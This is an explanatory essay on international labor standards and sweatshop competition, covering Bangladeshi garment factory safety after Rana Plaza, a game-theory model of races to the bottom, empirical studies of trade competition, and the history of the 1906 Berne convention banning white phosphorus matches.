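# International labor standards and the attempts to end sweatshop competition

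## What problem are international labor standards meant to solve?

An international labor standard is a minimum rule on the treatment of workers that applies to producers in several countries. The best-known standards are the treaties of the International Labour Organization (ILO), which since 1919 has brought governments, employers and workers together to adopt and supervise labor rules. Others appear in trade agreements, in customs law and in contracts between clothing brands and their suppliers. Nearly all deal with matters that countries also regulate at home, such as child labor, working hours, fire safety and the right to form a union. The usual reason for regulating them internationally as well is competition. A country or firm that treats its workers better may lose business to one that does not, and fear of that loss may keep it from improving conditions.

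David Hasanat, who owns the garment maker Viyellatex near Dhaka in Bangladesh, faced a version of this problem in 2013. He had spent more than $500,000 on a fire safety system with sprinklers at one factory, although Bangladeshi law did not require it. Carrier Management (2013) published his figures shortly after the collapse of Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories, killed more than 1,100 people. Running the factory cost him about 7 cents per worker per minute, so a T-shirt that took ten minutes to sew cost him 70 cents, and he had to charge 77 cents to make a 10 percent profit. Many buyers (the brands and retailers that order goods from factories they usually do not own) refused to pay that much. They named a target price and told him that other factories had offered it.

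The sums were small compared with the price of the clothes. Scott Nova of the Worker Rights Consortium, a watchdog group in Washington, told the same outlet that bringing Bangladesh's factories up to American safety standards would cost at most $3 billion. Ten cents on each exported garment would raise $700 million a year, nearly enough to cover it in four years. But that would add $100,000 to an order of a million garments, which a buyer's competitors might not pay. At a meeting in Dhaka in April 2011, retailers discussed an enforceable agreement to pay prices that would cover safety repairs. Bloomberg News' *Wal-Mart Nixed Paying Bangladesh Suppliers to Fight Fire* (2012) reports that sourcing executives from Walmart and Gap called such investments financially unfeasible for the brands.

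Hasanat's buyers quoted prices from rival factories, and Bangladesh alone had some 5,000 factories. A national safety law that inspectors enforced would impose the same cost on all of those, but not on factories in Vietnam or India, and buyers can move orders abroad quickly. Factory owners said in AsiaOne's *Global brands shift hundreds of millions in orders from Bangladesh to India* (2026) that retailers including Zara and H&M moved about $254 million of orders from Bangladesh to other Asian countries in the first eighteen days of November 2026. The owners blamed labor unrest and rising costs, not spending on safety, so the episode shows little more than how mobile orders are. Still, a minister who wanted to make every factory add fire exits would have to consider the risk of losing orders.

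### Wages, working conditions and organizing rights

People who argue about "labor standards" often mean different things by the term. In *Trade, investment and labour*, Zandvliet (2019) separates the right to organize, bargain collectively and strike from rules that directly set outcomes. Among these rules, he distinguishes those on wages and hours from those on working conditions such as health and safety.

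The difference matters most for wages. In 2013 a seamstress earned less than $50 a month in Bangladesh, about $100 in Vietnam and $235 in China. Low wages were the main reason Bangladesh had a clothing industry at all, and a single global minimum wage would have destroyed it. The ILO's wage standards instead require a country to have a system for setting minimum wages suited to its own level of development, as *Rules of the game* (2019) explains. Safety is easier to standardize because a locked exit is equally deadly everywhere. Organizing rights do not prescribe a result, since workers may use them to bargain for higher pay, wider stairways or neither.

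An ILO convention is a treaty that binds only the states that ratify it, while a recommendation is not binding. The ILO classes some subjects as fundamental labor rights: freedom of association and collective bargaining, and the elimination of forced labor, child labor and discrimination. In June 2022 it added a safe and healthy working environment, after what its legal adviser, George Politakis, describes as three years of negotiation. The list includes no wage level, which partly answers critics in poorer countries, who suspect that talk of labor rights is a way to take away their cost advantage.

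### A game with two countries

A small model makes the competition argument precise. Countries A and B both sew clothes for the same foreign buyers, and both have unsafe factories. Making a country's factories safe is worth 60 to its workers, in lives and injuries avoided, and costs 40. If one country upgrades alone, its prices rise and it loses orders worth *x*, which its rival gains. If both upgrade, their prices rise together and no orders move. Measured against the starting point, where neither has upgraded, the four possible outcomes are these:

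| | B upgrades | B stays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A upgrades** | A: 20, B: 20 | A: 20 − *x*, B: *x* |
| **A stays unsafe** | A: *x*, B: 20 − *x* | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B stays unsafe, A gets 20 − *x* by upgrading and 0 by staying unsafe. If B upgrades, A gets 20 by upgrading and *x* by staying unsafe. In both cases, A does better by upgrading only when *x* is below 20.

If *x* is 10, each country does best to upgrade, even alone, and the countries don't need a treaty. If *x* is 30, a country that upgrades alone ends up at −10, while its rival collects 30. Both therefore stay unsafe and get 0, although each would have had 20 if they had upgraded together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game theory example of individually sensible choices that leave everyone worse off. Heintz (2002) uses it in *Global Labor Standards* to make the case for international rules. Every upgrade adds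 20 to the two countries' combined total, however large *x* is, because the orders worth *x* only move from one country to the other.

The same example can run in reverse, with two safe countries starting at 20 each and *x* equal to 30. If A abandons its safety rules, it rises to 30 and B falls to −10. B then abandons its own rules to get back to 0, and its orders return, leaving A at 0 as well. This is a race to the bottom, in which each government or firm lowers standards because its competitors have lowered theirs. That is a stronger claim than that competition discourages improvement, and whether it describes real trade is disputed. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, found no evidence that export competition had caused one.

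A penalty on the unsafe producer can remove the trap. An outside party, such as the government of the country that buys the clothes, could charge any country that stays unsafe an amount *p*. With *x* at 30, staying unsafe then brings 30 − *p* if the rival upgrades and −*p* if it does not. Upgrading still brings 20 and −10, so it is better in both cases once *p* is more than 10 (in general, more than *x* − 20). With a penalty of 15, both countries upgrade, both get 20, and neither pays the penalty. But the penalty has to be credible. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, it must exceed 20 to have the same effect.

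The penalty's effect also depends on when it applies. If it falls only on a country that undercuts a rival which has already upgraded, two safe countries will stay safe, but two unsafe ones will stay unsafe unless they upgrade together, since whichever upgrades first still drops to −10. This is why governments negotiating labor treaties have so often cared more about who else would sign than about what the text required.

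The model leaves out at least two things that could defeat a standard in practice. One is a third country, C, outside the scheme. If A and B upgrade under threat of a penalty, buyers can move their orders to C. This displacement, the movement of orders, production or workers to places or sectors that a standard does not cover, can also happen within a country. Heintz warns that stricter rules for registered factories may push sewing into homes and unregistered workshops.

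The game also leaves out politics. It assumes that a government counts the full gain of 60, but that gain goes to workers, while factory owners may have to pay much of the cost of 40. A government close to the owners might count the workers' gain as only 30. It would then see upgrading as a loss of 10 even without foreign competitors, and an agreement that stopped all competition on safety would not change its decision. Kalpona Akter, who ran a center that helped Bangladeshi garment workers unionize, told Carrier Management in 2013 that the government and factory owners targeted unions to cut their membership and keep workers from organizing. In such cases, organizing rights may do more than a safety rule, because they change whose gains the government has to count.

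The cost of 40 is also open to dispute. The ILO holds that safety standards can save money by preventing accidents, and that better conditions often go together with higher productivity. Heintz asks why, if higher standards are profitable, employers do not adopt them on their own. He suggests that some firms are stuck in a low-wage, low-productivity pattern or look only at the short term. He also says that the claim needs more evidence. To the extent that it holds, the net cost is lower, rivals have a smaller price advantage, and the trap is less likely to arise.

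### From Necker to the ILO

The reasoning is older than the factory system in most of Europe. In 1788 the French statesman and financier Jacques Necker, in *Of the importance of religious opinions*, answered the complaint that a weekly day of rest made a country poorer. He argued that national strength is relative, so a custom common to all of Europe cannot weaken any one state. If one state alone abolished the Sabbath, it would probably gain "a degree of superiority", but it would lose that advantage as soon as others did the same. Necker thought that workers would gain nothing either, because employers would soon cut daily pay until seven days of work earned what six had earned before.

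Necker was defending a common standard that already existed, whereas the reformers of the next century wanted to create new ones. By 1818 Robert Owen, a Welsh-born industrialist, was urging the governments of continental Europe to adopt labor standards. In 1831 wool manufacturers from Scotland and the north of England opposed a bill that would have limited work to eleven hours a day, ended night work for children and set a minimum age of nine. They said it would help foreign manufacturers by making British goods more expensive. Charles Hindley, a British politician who had supported the bill, later told a Royal Commission that working conditions were as fit a subject for treaties as the slave trade. Daniel Legrand, a manufacturer in Alsace, argued in the 1850s that an international law was the only way to help workers without upsetting the competitive balance between countries.

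Legrand was wrong to say "only", because countries also passed labor laws without waiting for a treaty. Zandvliet reproduces data on eighteen states between 1880 and 1913, when country after country introduced factory inspection, minimum ages and accident compensation even though trade was becoming much cheaper. Arthur Fontaine explained in 1920 that the worst abuses had been too shocking for the public to tolerate any delay, and that international agreement became important once legislators turned to "less serious abuses". This fits the game rather well. Competition could deter a country from a reform worth only a little more than it costs, but if a reform is worth 200 and costs 40, no plausible loss of orders will make it a bad choice.

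Governments first tried to influence each other's labor laws through tariffs and commercial treaties. In 1904, France lowered tariffs on Italian goods and promised Italian migrants equal treatment in exchange for Italy's promise to enforce a broad set of labor standards. The two countries had fought a trade war from 1886 into the early 1890s. Their agreement was the only comprehensive labor agreement between two states to take effect before the First World War. Efforts involving more countries had moved slowly. Fifteen states met in Berlin in 1890 but passed only voluntary resolutions on mines, Sunday work, and the labor of women and children. The first multilateral labor conventions, on white phosphorus matches and night work by women, followed in 1906.

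The Paris Peace Conference then created the ILO in 1919. Fear of revolution after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia was a large part of the motive, but the preamble to the ILO's constitution also includes the competition argument. It calls any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that want to improve their own. Albert Thomas, the ILO's first director, applied this argument in 1927 when he wrote that labor conventions were a network of mutual obligations, so a state could not be allowed to ratify one and exempt itself from parts of it. The ILO still accepts no such reservations. According to Zandvliet, delegates who adopted conventions in those years assumed the economic need for them and did not try to prove it.

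### The levers, and how to judge them

Governments, unions and companies have since used five main methods to counter this kind of competition. The methods differ in who applies pressure and to whom, and each changes a different part of the competition.

| Lever | Who applies it | To whom | Effect in the two-country game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States, by mutual agreement | The states that ratify it | Both countries upgrade together, so no orders move |
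| Trade sanction | An importing government | An exporting country, or sometimes one factory | Adds a penalty for staying unsafe |
| Quota reward | An importing government | An exporting country whose factories comply | Adds a reward for upgrading |
| Private contract | Brands and retailers, often together with unions | Supplier factories, and the brands themselves | Buyers pay part of the 40 or promise to keep ordering |
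| Import ban | An importing government, through its customs service | Goods made under forbidden conditions | Closes the market in which the unsafe producer would have gained *x* |

More than one kind of pressure can act on the same industry. In June 2013, two months after Rana Plaza, the United States suspended Bangladesh's trade preferences, the lower tariffs that a rich country grants to poorer ones and can withdraw on its own. The European Union threatened to do the same, according to Human Rights Watch. Meanwhile, labor activists were pressing retailers to sign a contract with binding arbitration, public inspection reports and a duty on Western brands to pay for repairs. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) described these terms while the talks were still going on. Import bans are the oldest of the trade measures still in use. In the nineteenth century, many countries banned goods made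 by foreign prisoners, mainly to protect their firms and their free workers from cheap competition.

Three tests apply to each of these levers. The most basic is whether injuries, hours, pay or freedom to organize improved for the workers concerned. A ratified treaty or a signed code counts as an improvement only once something changes at the workplace. The second test is whether production or workers moved. A factory can pass every inspection because its dangerous work is now done somewhere else, and a rule that pushes workers out of bad jobs may leave them in worse ones.

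The remaining test is who pays. A penalty that works costs little to whoever imposes it, because nobody incurs it, whereas a reward has to be paid to every country that earns it while the scheme lasts. In either case, somebody still has to pay the 40 for the sprinklers and exits. Nova wanted retailers, consumers, middlemen and factory owners to share the cost of his ten cents a garment. If none of them will, workers can end up bearing it through lower wages or fewer jobs.

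## Does trade competition push labor standards down?

In the two-country game, if only one country makes its factories safe, it pays the full cost and also loses orders. The game leaves out foreign customers, who pay part of the cost when a country's exports become more expensive. *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards* (Im and McLaren, 2023) models that possibility. The model covers safety, breaks, clean bathrooms and other working conditions, and in most versions trade leads governments to set stricter standards.

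### When foreigners share the cost

In Im and McLaren's model, making the one consumer good takes many small tasks, and producers can have each done in a different country. A task costs the local wage times the labor it takes there. The labor needed varies at random, so every country is the cheapest place for some tasks, and producers send each task wherever it costs least. Better conditions please workers but slow them down. A rule that is 1 percent stricter adds 1 percent to the labor every task needs. Im and McLaren exclude improvements that also raise productivity, such as better lighting, because these involve no trade-off.

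Employers compete for workers, who care about both their wage *w* and their conditions *κ*. Each employer looks for the cheapest mix that will keep workers from leaving, and finds it where

*w* ξ′(*w*) = *κ* μ′(*κ*).

Here ξ and μ measure the satisfaction workers get from wages and from conditions, so the equation means that 1 percent more of either is worth the same to them. Im and McLaren assume that each side of the equation shrinks as its own variable, *w* or *κ*, grows, so a worker whose pay rises also wants better conditions.

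In a country closed to trade, a rule that is 1 percent stricter lowers output and wages by 1 percent. The government cares only about its workers' welfare, so it weighs the same gains and losses as employers do and has no reason to overrule them.

Suppose the country then opens to trade with another whose workers are good at different tasks. Specialization raises wages in both countries, and employers offer better conditions. The government now requires better conditions than employers would offer. When it tightens its rule, its workers get less done, but the price of each unit of their work rises because foreign workers cannot easily replace them. A rule that is 1 percent stricter therefore lowers the wage by less than 1 percent, and people abroad bear the rest of the cost.

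When *N* countries all differ from one another, the wage falls by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N* percent. The value of ρ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when one country's workers can more easily replace another's. If ρ is one half, the wage falls by 0.75 percent with two countries and 0.55 percent with ten. Standards keep rising as more countries join because each country specializes more narrowly and keeps some power over its price.

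This cost shifting is also why Im and McLaren conclude that governments set standards stricter than optimal. An optimal standard reflects everyone's costs, and in the model employers already provide it. A government that counts only 75 cents of each dollar of cost will add rules whose total cost exceeds their benefit.

### When a similar country joins

The result changes if a country's rivals can do the same work. In another version of the model, one rich "Northern" country trades with several "Southern" countries that are good at exactly the same tasks. The table applies Im and McLaren's formulas to countries of equal size, with ρ = 1/2 and conditions that start out the same everywhere.

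| Southern countries trading with the North | Southern wage (closed economy = 1) | Wage loss if one Southern country makes its rule 1 percent stricter |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed economy) | 1.00 | 1.00 percent |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.75 percent |
| 10 | 1.32 | 0.99 percent |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.00 percent |

In this model, trade with the North doubles the first Southern country's wage and shifts a quarter of the cost of regulation abroad. Each additional Southern country that joins erodes both gains. As wages fall, workers care more about money and less about conditions, and a government that tightens its rules alone loses work to other Southern countries. With enough new entrants, standards fall back toward their level without trade, but never below it.

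In Im and McLaren's interpretation, China's entry into the world economy should have raised labor standards in China and put pressure on those in Mexico, a close competitor, while Mexico's growing ties to American producers should have had the opposite effect. Chan and Ross had used the same two countries in *Racing to the bottom* (2003) to argue that labor-intensive manufacturing sets poor countries against one another. Im and McLaren concede that nobody can prove causation here. They also cite Ahn, Choi and Chung (2022), who studied South Korea after its minimum wage jumped in 2017 and 2018. Korean firms with foreign affiliates cut jobs at home and moved some production to subsidiaries elsewhere in East Asia, but not to those on other continents. This fits the model, although short distances may explain it just as well as similar skills do.

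The model's favorable conclusion about governments depends on strong assumptions. In the model, everyone has a job, so lost orders lower wages but never cause unemployment. Its governments answer to workers and not to factory owners. Its workers know what conditions a job offers and can leave for a better one, so an employer with locked exits has to pay extra to attract anyone. Real workers who cannot judge whether a building is sound, or who have nowhere else to go, will not get that extra pay. Employers then provide too little safety, and a rule that looks excessive in the model may be too weak in practice.

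### Bargaining rights and large exporters

Employers in this model offer decent conditions because doing so lets them pay lower wages. They have no such reason to offer bargaining rights. *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2021) covers those rights in a companion model, where a multinational firm chooses a country, sinks money into it and only then bargains with the workers. The government's labor law determines what share of the profit the workers get. A larger share raises their income, but it also drives some firms to other countries and keeps others from entering the industry.

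Cheaper offshoring does not change the government's choice, since it increases the gains and losses in the same proportion, but additional host countries do. With many similar hosts, each has only a small part of the world's profits to bargain over, yet even slightly stronger rights can drive away almost all of its multinationals. As the number of hosts grows, the workers' share shrinks toward zero. In both models, then, competition among many similar countries removes whatever the government would have added. Workers keep the working conditions that employers would provide anyway, but they have no bargaining rights left.

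An exporting country's size also affects its incentive to raise labor standards. Chau and Kanbur (2006), in *The Race to the Bottom, from the Bottom*, modeled poor countries that sell to the same rich market. As Im and McLaren explain in their summary, a large exporter that tightens its rules pushes up the price foreign consumers pay, so it has more reason to act than a small one. On this account, China could raise standards alone more easily than Cambodia. Whether exporters then lower their standards in response to each other depends on how demand in rich countries responds to price, the relative sizes of the large exporters, and the small exporters' share of the market. In an earlier version of the paper, Chau and Kanbur call such a race "possible but not inevitable".

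### Do countries follow one another?

Either answer is possible in theory, so the answer depends on what governments have done. Much of the evidence comes from an index that Layna Mosley and Saika Uno compiled from reports by the US State Department, the ILO and an international union confederation. It scores countries on 37 kinds of violation of the rights to organize, bargain and strike, in law and in practice. In *Racing to the bottom or climbing to the top?* (2007), Mosley and Uno compared 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Labor rights were stronger where more foreign investment came in, but weaker where trade competition was greater. Im and McLaren point out that such correlations can mislead. For example, a new pro-business government may restrict unions and cut corporate taxes at the same time, and the tax cut may then attract investment.

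Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, tested more directly whether a country's score falls when other countries' scores fall, and found that it does, using data on 135 countries over 17 years. A 2011 draft of their paper, covering 148 developing countries, compared each country's score with the average of all the others, weighted toward larger economies. When that average fell by one point, the country's own score fell by 0.41. A fall of one standard deviation (2.4 points) in the average therefore lowered the country's score by about one point, or 3.8 percent of the mean. The response was clearer in enforcement than in law, perhaps because governments draw less criticism for ignoring violations than for repealing laws. It was strongest among countries whose standards were already weak.

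The pattern appeared in Latin America, but in Asia, where Bangladesh, Vietnam and China compete for clothing orders, the relationship was negative. When Davies and Vadlamannati left out China and India, they found no significant relationship in Asia.

A more serious doubt about the main result is that average scores declined over the period, and something other than competition may have lowered them in many countries at once. A common remedy is to remove whatever affects all countries in a given year. When Davies and Vadlamannati did this, the relationship turned strongly negative. They argue that the remedy biases the estimate, because a country with a high score is always compared with an average that excludes it, so they used a steady time trend instead. Their defense is fair, but a steady trend cannot account for a sudden shock that hits many countries together. The 0.41 estimate may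 therefore include effects other than competition.

Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, also found that countries undercut one another, this time on rules about dismissing employees. Kamata (2020), in *Labor Market Flexibility and Inward Foreign Direct Investment*, describes Olney's data as covering 26 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the sales of American-owned companies there. Looser rules attracted more American investment, especially the kinds that move most easily, and the strictness of a country's rules was correlated with that of its neighbors' rules. In Kamata's own analysis of 51 countries from 1985 to 2015, rules that were 1 percent looser were associated with 1.2 percent more foreign investment the following year, though chiefly in long-standing OECD members. These findings mainly concern notice periods and severance pay in rich countries, which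 are very different from fire safety in Dhaka.

### A stricter test

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, who found no race to the bottom, think that earlier studies measured competition badly. Those studies mixed improvements in labor standards with declines, although a race to the bottom involves only declines. The studies also identified competitors too crudely. One sorted exports into ten broad categories, which could make a cork exporter look like a rival of a steel exporter. None took account of how much each competitor exported, even though competition from China affects Cambodia far more than the reverse. A standard statistical adjustment also treated all countries as facing the same total pressure, even though South Korea is more exposed to world markets than North Korea.

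Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi therefore kept only the cases in which labor rights in a country's competitors had worsened overall from one year to the next. They matched countries by narrower product groups, gave more weight to large exporters and let total pressure vary. Their fifth criticism was that a country affects its competitors as well as responding to them. To isolate the competitors' influence, they used competitors' democracy and government ideology to predict those countries' labor rights, then tested whether the predicted changes affected the country in question.

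They ran the test on 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and, with a different index, on 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. A race would produce a clearly positive coefficient. The first sample gave 0.004, with a standard error of 0.025, and the second gave −0.025, with a standard error of 0.060. Neither differs meaningfully from zero. (The competition measures use different scales, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.41.)

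The result held when they looked only at low- and middle-income countries, and when they left out democracies. They also found no race to the bottom when they undid several of their own corrections by putting improvements back in, ignoring export volumes, or no longer adjusting for two-way influence. Only one version, with the ten broad export categories, gave weak evidence of a race. These checks strengthen their finding, but also mean that the five criticisms do not really explain why Davies and Vadlamannati got a different answer. The two teams may have studied different kinds of competition, one for foreign investment and the other for export markets.

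Even if competition doesn't push labor standards down, it could do harm by keeping them from rising. Researchers call this regulatory chill. Esty and Geradin argued in 1998 that nobody could prove it, because that would require measuring increases that never happened. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi tested for it indirectly. If fear of competitors holds a government back, that government should become more willing to improve labor rights once those competitors improve theirs. They found no evidence of this.

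The two-country game shows how that test can miss the effect of competition. When enough orders are at stake, each country stays unsafe whatever its rival does. Competition then blocks reform in both, but because neither responds to a change in the other, the test would not detect it. A search for a downward race would miss it too. In their companion paper, Im and McLaren similarly distinguish how strongly countries react to one another from whether more globalization lowers standards overall. When they tested the latter, they found little evidence that globalization strengthens or weakens bargaining rights.

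### Safety inside factories

None of these cross-country studies measured safety. Mosley and Uno's index leaves out working conditions, and Im and McLaren say that good, internationally comparable data on them do not exist. Union rights are a poor substitute, because a government's treatment of unions is a poor guide to how well it inspects for fire hazards or enforces its building code. Because the index counts reported violations, a country's score can also get worse when workers become confident enough to complain.

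National scores also don't show whether regions within a country undercut each other. Lim (2023), in *Fragmented Labor Regime*, argues that Chinese regions competing for foreign investment weakened labor regulation, and that this led to workers' protests.

Im and McLaren mention a case from India that does involve safety. In 2014 the Indian government began cutting regulation to attract foreign investors by climbing the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, which tended to reward looser rules. Workplace fires and accidents then surged, killing 6,500 people from 2015 to 2020, and some commentators blamed the policy. But we cannot tell from the death toll alone how many people would have died under the old rules.

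An Indonesian labor force survey asked workers whether safety, medical benefits and other conditions had improved since the previous year. Im and McLaren report that Robertson and colleagues (2009) found improvements were reported more often by workers in textiles and clothing, which had grown sharply with foreign investment, than by workers in agriculture, which had shrunk. The textile and clothing workers also earned much more. This is some evidence against a race to the bottom in that industry, but it relies on what workers can see for themselves, and they are more likely to notice a cleaner bathroom than a structurally weak column.

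## Why did the 1906 ban on white phosphorus matches work?

White phosphorus, an ingredient of match heads, was the first workplace poison that governments agreed by treaty to ban. Also called yellow phosphorus, it let people strike a match on any rough surface. Factory workers breathed its vapor and got it on their skin when they handled damp matches, as Devlin explains in *A historical review of 'phossy jaw'* (2023). John Andrews, an American labor reformer, described the effects in a study published by the US Bureau of Labor (1910). Doctors generally believed that the poison entered through decayed teeth and spread along the jaw. The teeth fell out and the bone slowly decomposed. Surgeons often had to remove an entire jaw, and some workers died.

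In 1845, a Viennese doctor published nine cases of phosphorus necrosis, five of them fatal. By 1865, when the medical note *Phosphor-Necrosis* appeared, another doctor was proposing a legal ban. Most governments tried regulation first, ordering factories to provide ventilation, mouthwash and dental inspections. Denmark issued such rules in 1866, but investigators then found a disproportionate number of cases in a factory that obeyed all of them. Finland banned white phosphorus in 1872. Denmark banned it in 1874 and had no known case in the next 35 years.

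Danish consumers got used to safety matches, which light only when struck on a strip of harmless red phosphorus on the box. But in Switzerland, where a ban took effect in 1881, people protested about the poor quality of the new matches, and the country repealed the ban in 1882.

A good substitute came from France, where the state had a monopoly on matches and had to compensate sick workers. When those payments reduced its profits, it set experts to work on a replacement. They found that phosphorus sesquisulphide made a harmless match that would strike anywhere. France stopped using white phosphorus in 1897, and its factories had no cases of the disease afterwards. Switzerland banned white phosphorus again in 1898, and the Netherlands followed in 1901.

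Private companies were slower to change. A few years before Andrews's study, one American company put thousands of boxes of harmless matches on the market. They cost less than 5 percent more to make, according to its president, but customers did not know about the danger and did not ask for them, so the company went back to the poisonous kind. Andrews concluded that many manufacturers would gladly switch, but that none could afford to do so alone.

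### What the treaty required

A national ban was hardest for countries that exported matches. Belgian manufacturers said in 1895 that they wanted a ban as soon as other countries would adopt one too. Herbert Gladstone, the British Home Secretary, told Parliament that Norway and Sweden banned the sale of white phosphorus matches at home but let their factories make them for export (Hansard, 1908). The policy protected Swedish customers but not the Swedish workers who made matches for export.

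The International Association for Labour Legislation, a private body that opened its office in Basel in 1901, took up the problem. The Belgian government explained in Kamer der Volksvertegenwoordigers' *Ontwerp van wet houdende goedkeuring van de internationale Overeenkomst betreffende verboden nachtarbeid* (1907), a bill and memorandum for its parliament, that the association began with subjects on which international agreement looked least difficult. These were white phosphorus and night work by women. At the association's request, Switzerland invited governments to Berne. Experts agreed on the principles of two treaties in May 1905, and diplomats turned them into conventions in September 1906.

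The phosphorus convention required each state to prohibit "the manufacture, importation, and sale" of matches containing white phosphorus. The UK Treaty Series' *Accession of the United Kingdom to the International Convention Signed at Berne* (1909) contains the full text. States had to enforce the ban on their own territory and send one another their laws and reports, but the convention created no inspectors or penalties.

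The ban covered imports and sales as well as manufacture because a country that banned only manufacture would lose business to foreign companies, which could sell poisonous matches there for slightly less than its own makers charged for safe ones. Workers abroad would then get the disease instead. If the country also bans imports and sales, its own makers don't lose customers at home to poisonous matches, and any foreign company that wants to sell there has to switch too, whether or not its government has signed the treaty. A country outside the treaty therefore can't use white phosphorus to win sales in member countries. It keeps its price advantage only in countries that still allow poisonous matches, and each new member makes that market smaller.

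But the convention could not protect a member's exports to those remaining countries. Belgium refused to sign in 1906 because Japan, a leading producer, and some of the states at the 1905 conference had not accepted the ban. Austria-Hungary, Britain, Portugal, Spain and Sweden also did not sign. The seven signatories were Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Switzerland.

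### Britain and the United States

Gladstone confirmed that the government had told Britain's delegates not to sign (Hansard, 1906). In a debate the following April, the Earl of Lytton complained that Britain would join only if every other exporting country did (Hansard, 1907). He said the British government had known this was impossible, because the US Constitution did not let the federal government bind the states to such an agreement. Earl Beauchamp answered for the government that the special factory rules of 1900 were working. He said they had cut the disease to five cases in five years, with only one since.

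By December 1908 the British government had changed its mind about the ban. It had tried to tighten the factory rules and found that stricter ones would be expensive for the industry. Beauchamp told the Lords that all the British match makers had offered to give up white phosphorus if Parliament also banned imports of such matches (Hansard 1908). Britain had imported about 10 million gross of boxes in 1907 (a gross is 144), and probably more than 2 million gross contained white phosphorus. Once Britain was willing to ban these imports, it no longer needed every exporting country to sign.

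Patents were the remaining obstacle. Bryant & May, a leading British match maker, had bought the patent rights to a safe form of phosphorus in 1900, according to the *Chronology of the global match industry*, so a ban could have left its competitors with nothing to sell. In Hansard's *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Bill*, the Earl of Ronaldshay warned that the ban would create a match trust, and Gladstone replied that the patent holders had agreed to license their processes for a nominal fee. The *White Phosphorus Matches Prohibition Act 1908* (Irish Statute Book) also let the Board of Trade force them to do so.

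In the United States, the competition problem arose between the states. *Kindling a Flame under Federalism* (Moss 1994) describes how nearly everyone involved supported a ban, but no state wanted to go first and drive the industry across its border. The federal government had no power to regulate production within a state, but it could tax. Reformers and business leaders therefore persuaded Congress in 1912 to tax white phosphorus matches so heavily that nobody could profitably make them. Production had ended by July 1913. Since American factories exported only about 1 percent of their matches, a national rule removed almost all of the competition they feared.

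The Diamond Match Company, which owned the American patent on the substitute, had already promised in writing to share it on equal terms if the law banned white phosphorus. Founder Profiles' *Fabricated Goods*, a company history, gives a more flattering account, in which Diamond opened its patent to all competitors in 1911 at President Taft's personal urging.

Several large producers joined the convention only after the war. In 1919 the first conference of the new ILO recommended that all its members join, and the New Zealand Herald's *Phosphorus in Matches* (1924) reported that 13 countries had done so. According to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Convention prohibiting the use of white (yellow) phosphorus*), India joined in December 1919, Sweden in 1920, Japan in 1921 and China in 1923. Belgium, which had cited Japan's absence in 1906, joined fourteen months after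 Japan. These dates don't show when all workshops stopped using white phosphorus.

### The treaty on women's night work

Thirteen countries, including Belgium, Britain and Sweden, signed the other Berne convention. It gave women in industrial workplaces with more than ten workers at least eleven hours of rest at night, including the hours from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. It allowed exceptions for emergencies, perishable materials and seasonal trades, and gave beet sugar factories and wool spinners ten years to adapt.

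For most signatories, the ban on night work for women was a small change. The International Labour Office's *The International Protection of Women Workers* (1921) lists the many western European countries that already restricted it. The association had estimated that a million women could be made to work nights in states without a ban, but the Office thought that only a few thousand did in the western European countries concerned. The convention did not restrict imports, and customs officers could hardly have enforced such a rule, because cloth woven at night looks like any other cloth.

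The phosphorus ban was easier to defend against claims of unequal treatment than the ban on night work for women, since it protected men and women alike and did not exclude anyone from a job. Governments set most of the night-work protections aside during the First World War, according to EBSCO's *Bern Convention Prohibits Night Work for Women*. By then, special rules for women were already under attack. At a 1913 conference in Berne, Norway's delegate demanded the same labor laws for men and women. In 1919 a women's delegation told the labor commission of the Paris Peace Conference that such rules mostly shut women out of some industries and left them free to do other harmful work. The ILO kept the night-work ban anyway, and in 1919 replaced the convention with one that also covered small workplaces.

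### Why this ban was easy

The ban probably worked mainly because there was a cheap substitute for white phosphorus. Switzerland tried much the same ban twice. The first attempt failed when the available substitutes were poor, and the second lasted once a good one existed. But even with a substitute available, one American company gave up its harmless matches. The substitute made a ban cheap to comply with, but companies still needed a rule that applied to their competitors.

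The poison was also easier to detect than the disease. British inspectors could have samples from a factory analyzed. Enforcing hygiene rules meant checking that workers washed their hands and rinsed their mouths, and counting injuries was even less reliable. German manufacturers, doctors and patients concealed cases for years. In the United States, government agents who visited 15 factories found 16 cases, while Andrews found 82 by visiting the homes of workers from just three.

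The visible horror of phossy jaw is a weaker explanation for the ban's success than it first seems. Governments had known about the disease for sixty years, and Britain acted when its cases had almost disappeared. Gladstone told Parliament that even one recent case would have justified a bill that involved "no trouble or expense", so his argument depended on the low cost as much as on the horror. Some governments also had reasons to act that were unrelated to match workers. Denmark blamed strike-anywhere matches for 291 of 5,041 fires over ten years, and phosphorus matches for 18 of 32 poisonings.

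Bargaining was easier because there were few producers. Only ten British factories used white phosphorus in 1908, and the United States had 16 match factories in 1909, down from 75 in 1870. Governments could consult a group this small and get its members to share a patent. Even so, the American manufacturers did not switch until the law forced them to.

Many countries had acted before the treaty or did so outside it:

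| Country | National measure | Relation to the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Ban in 1872 | Joined in 1921 |
| Denmark | Ban in 1874 | Signed in 1906 |
| Russia | Special tax from 1892 | Never joined |
| France | Ban in 1897 | Signed in 1906 |
| Switzerland | Ban in 1881, repealed in 1882; new ban in 1898 | Signed in 1906 |
| Netherlands | Ban in 1901 | Signed in 1906 |
| Britain | Law passed in 1908, in force from 1910 | Joined in 1908 |
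| United States | Prohibitive tax passed in 1912 | Never joined |

Four of the seven original signatories already had bans, and Luxembourg had no match industry, so the treaty can have changed manufacturing law in at most two of them, Germany and Italy. By 1906, Russia's tax had reduced white phosphorus matches to one in fifty of the country's matches. Britain's treaty obligation took effect at the end of 1913, almost four years after its own ban.

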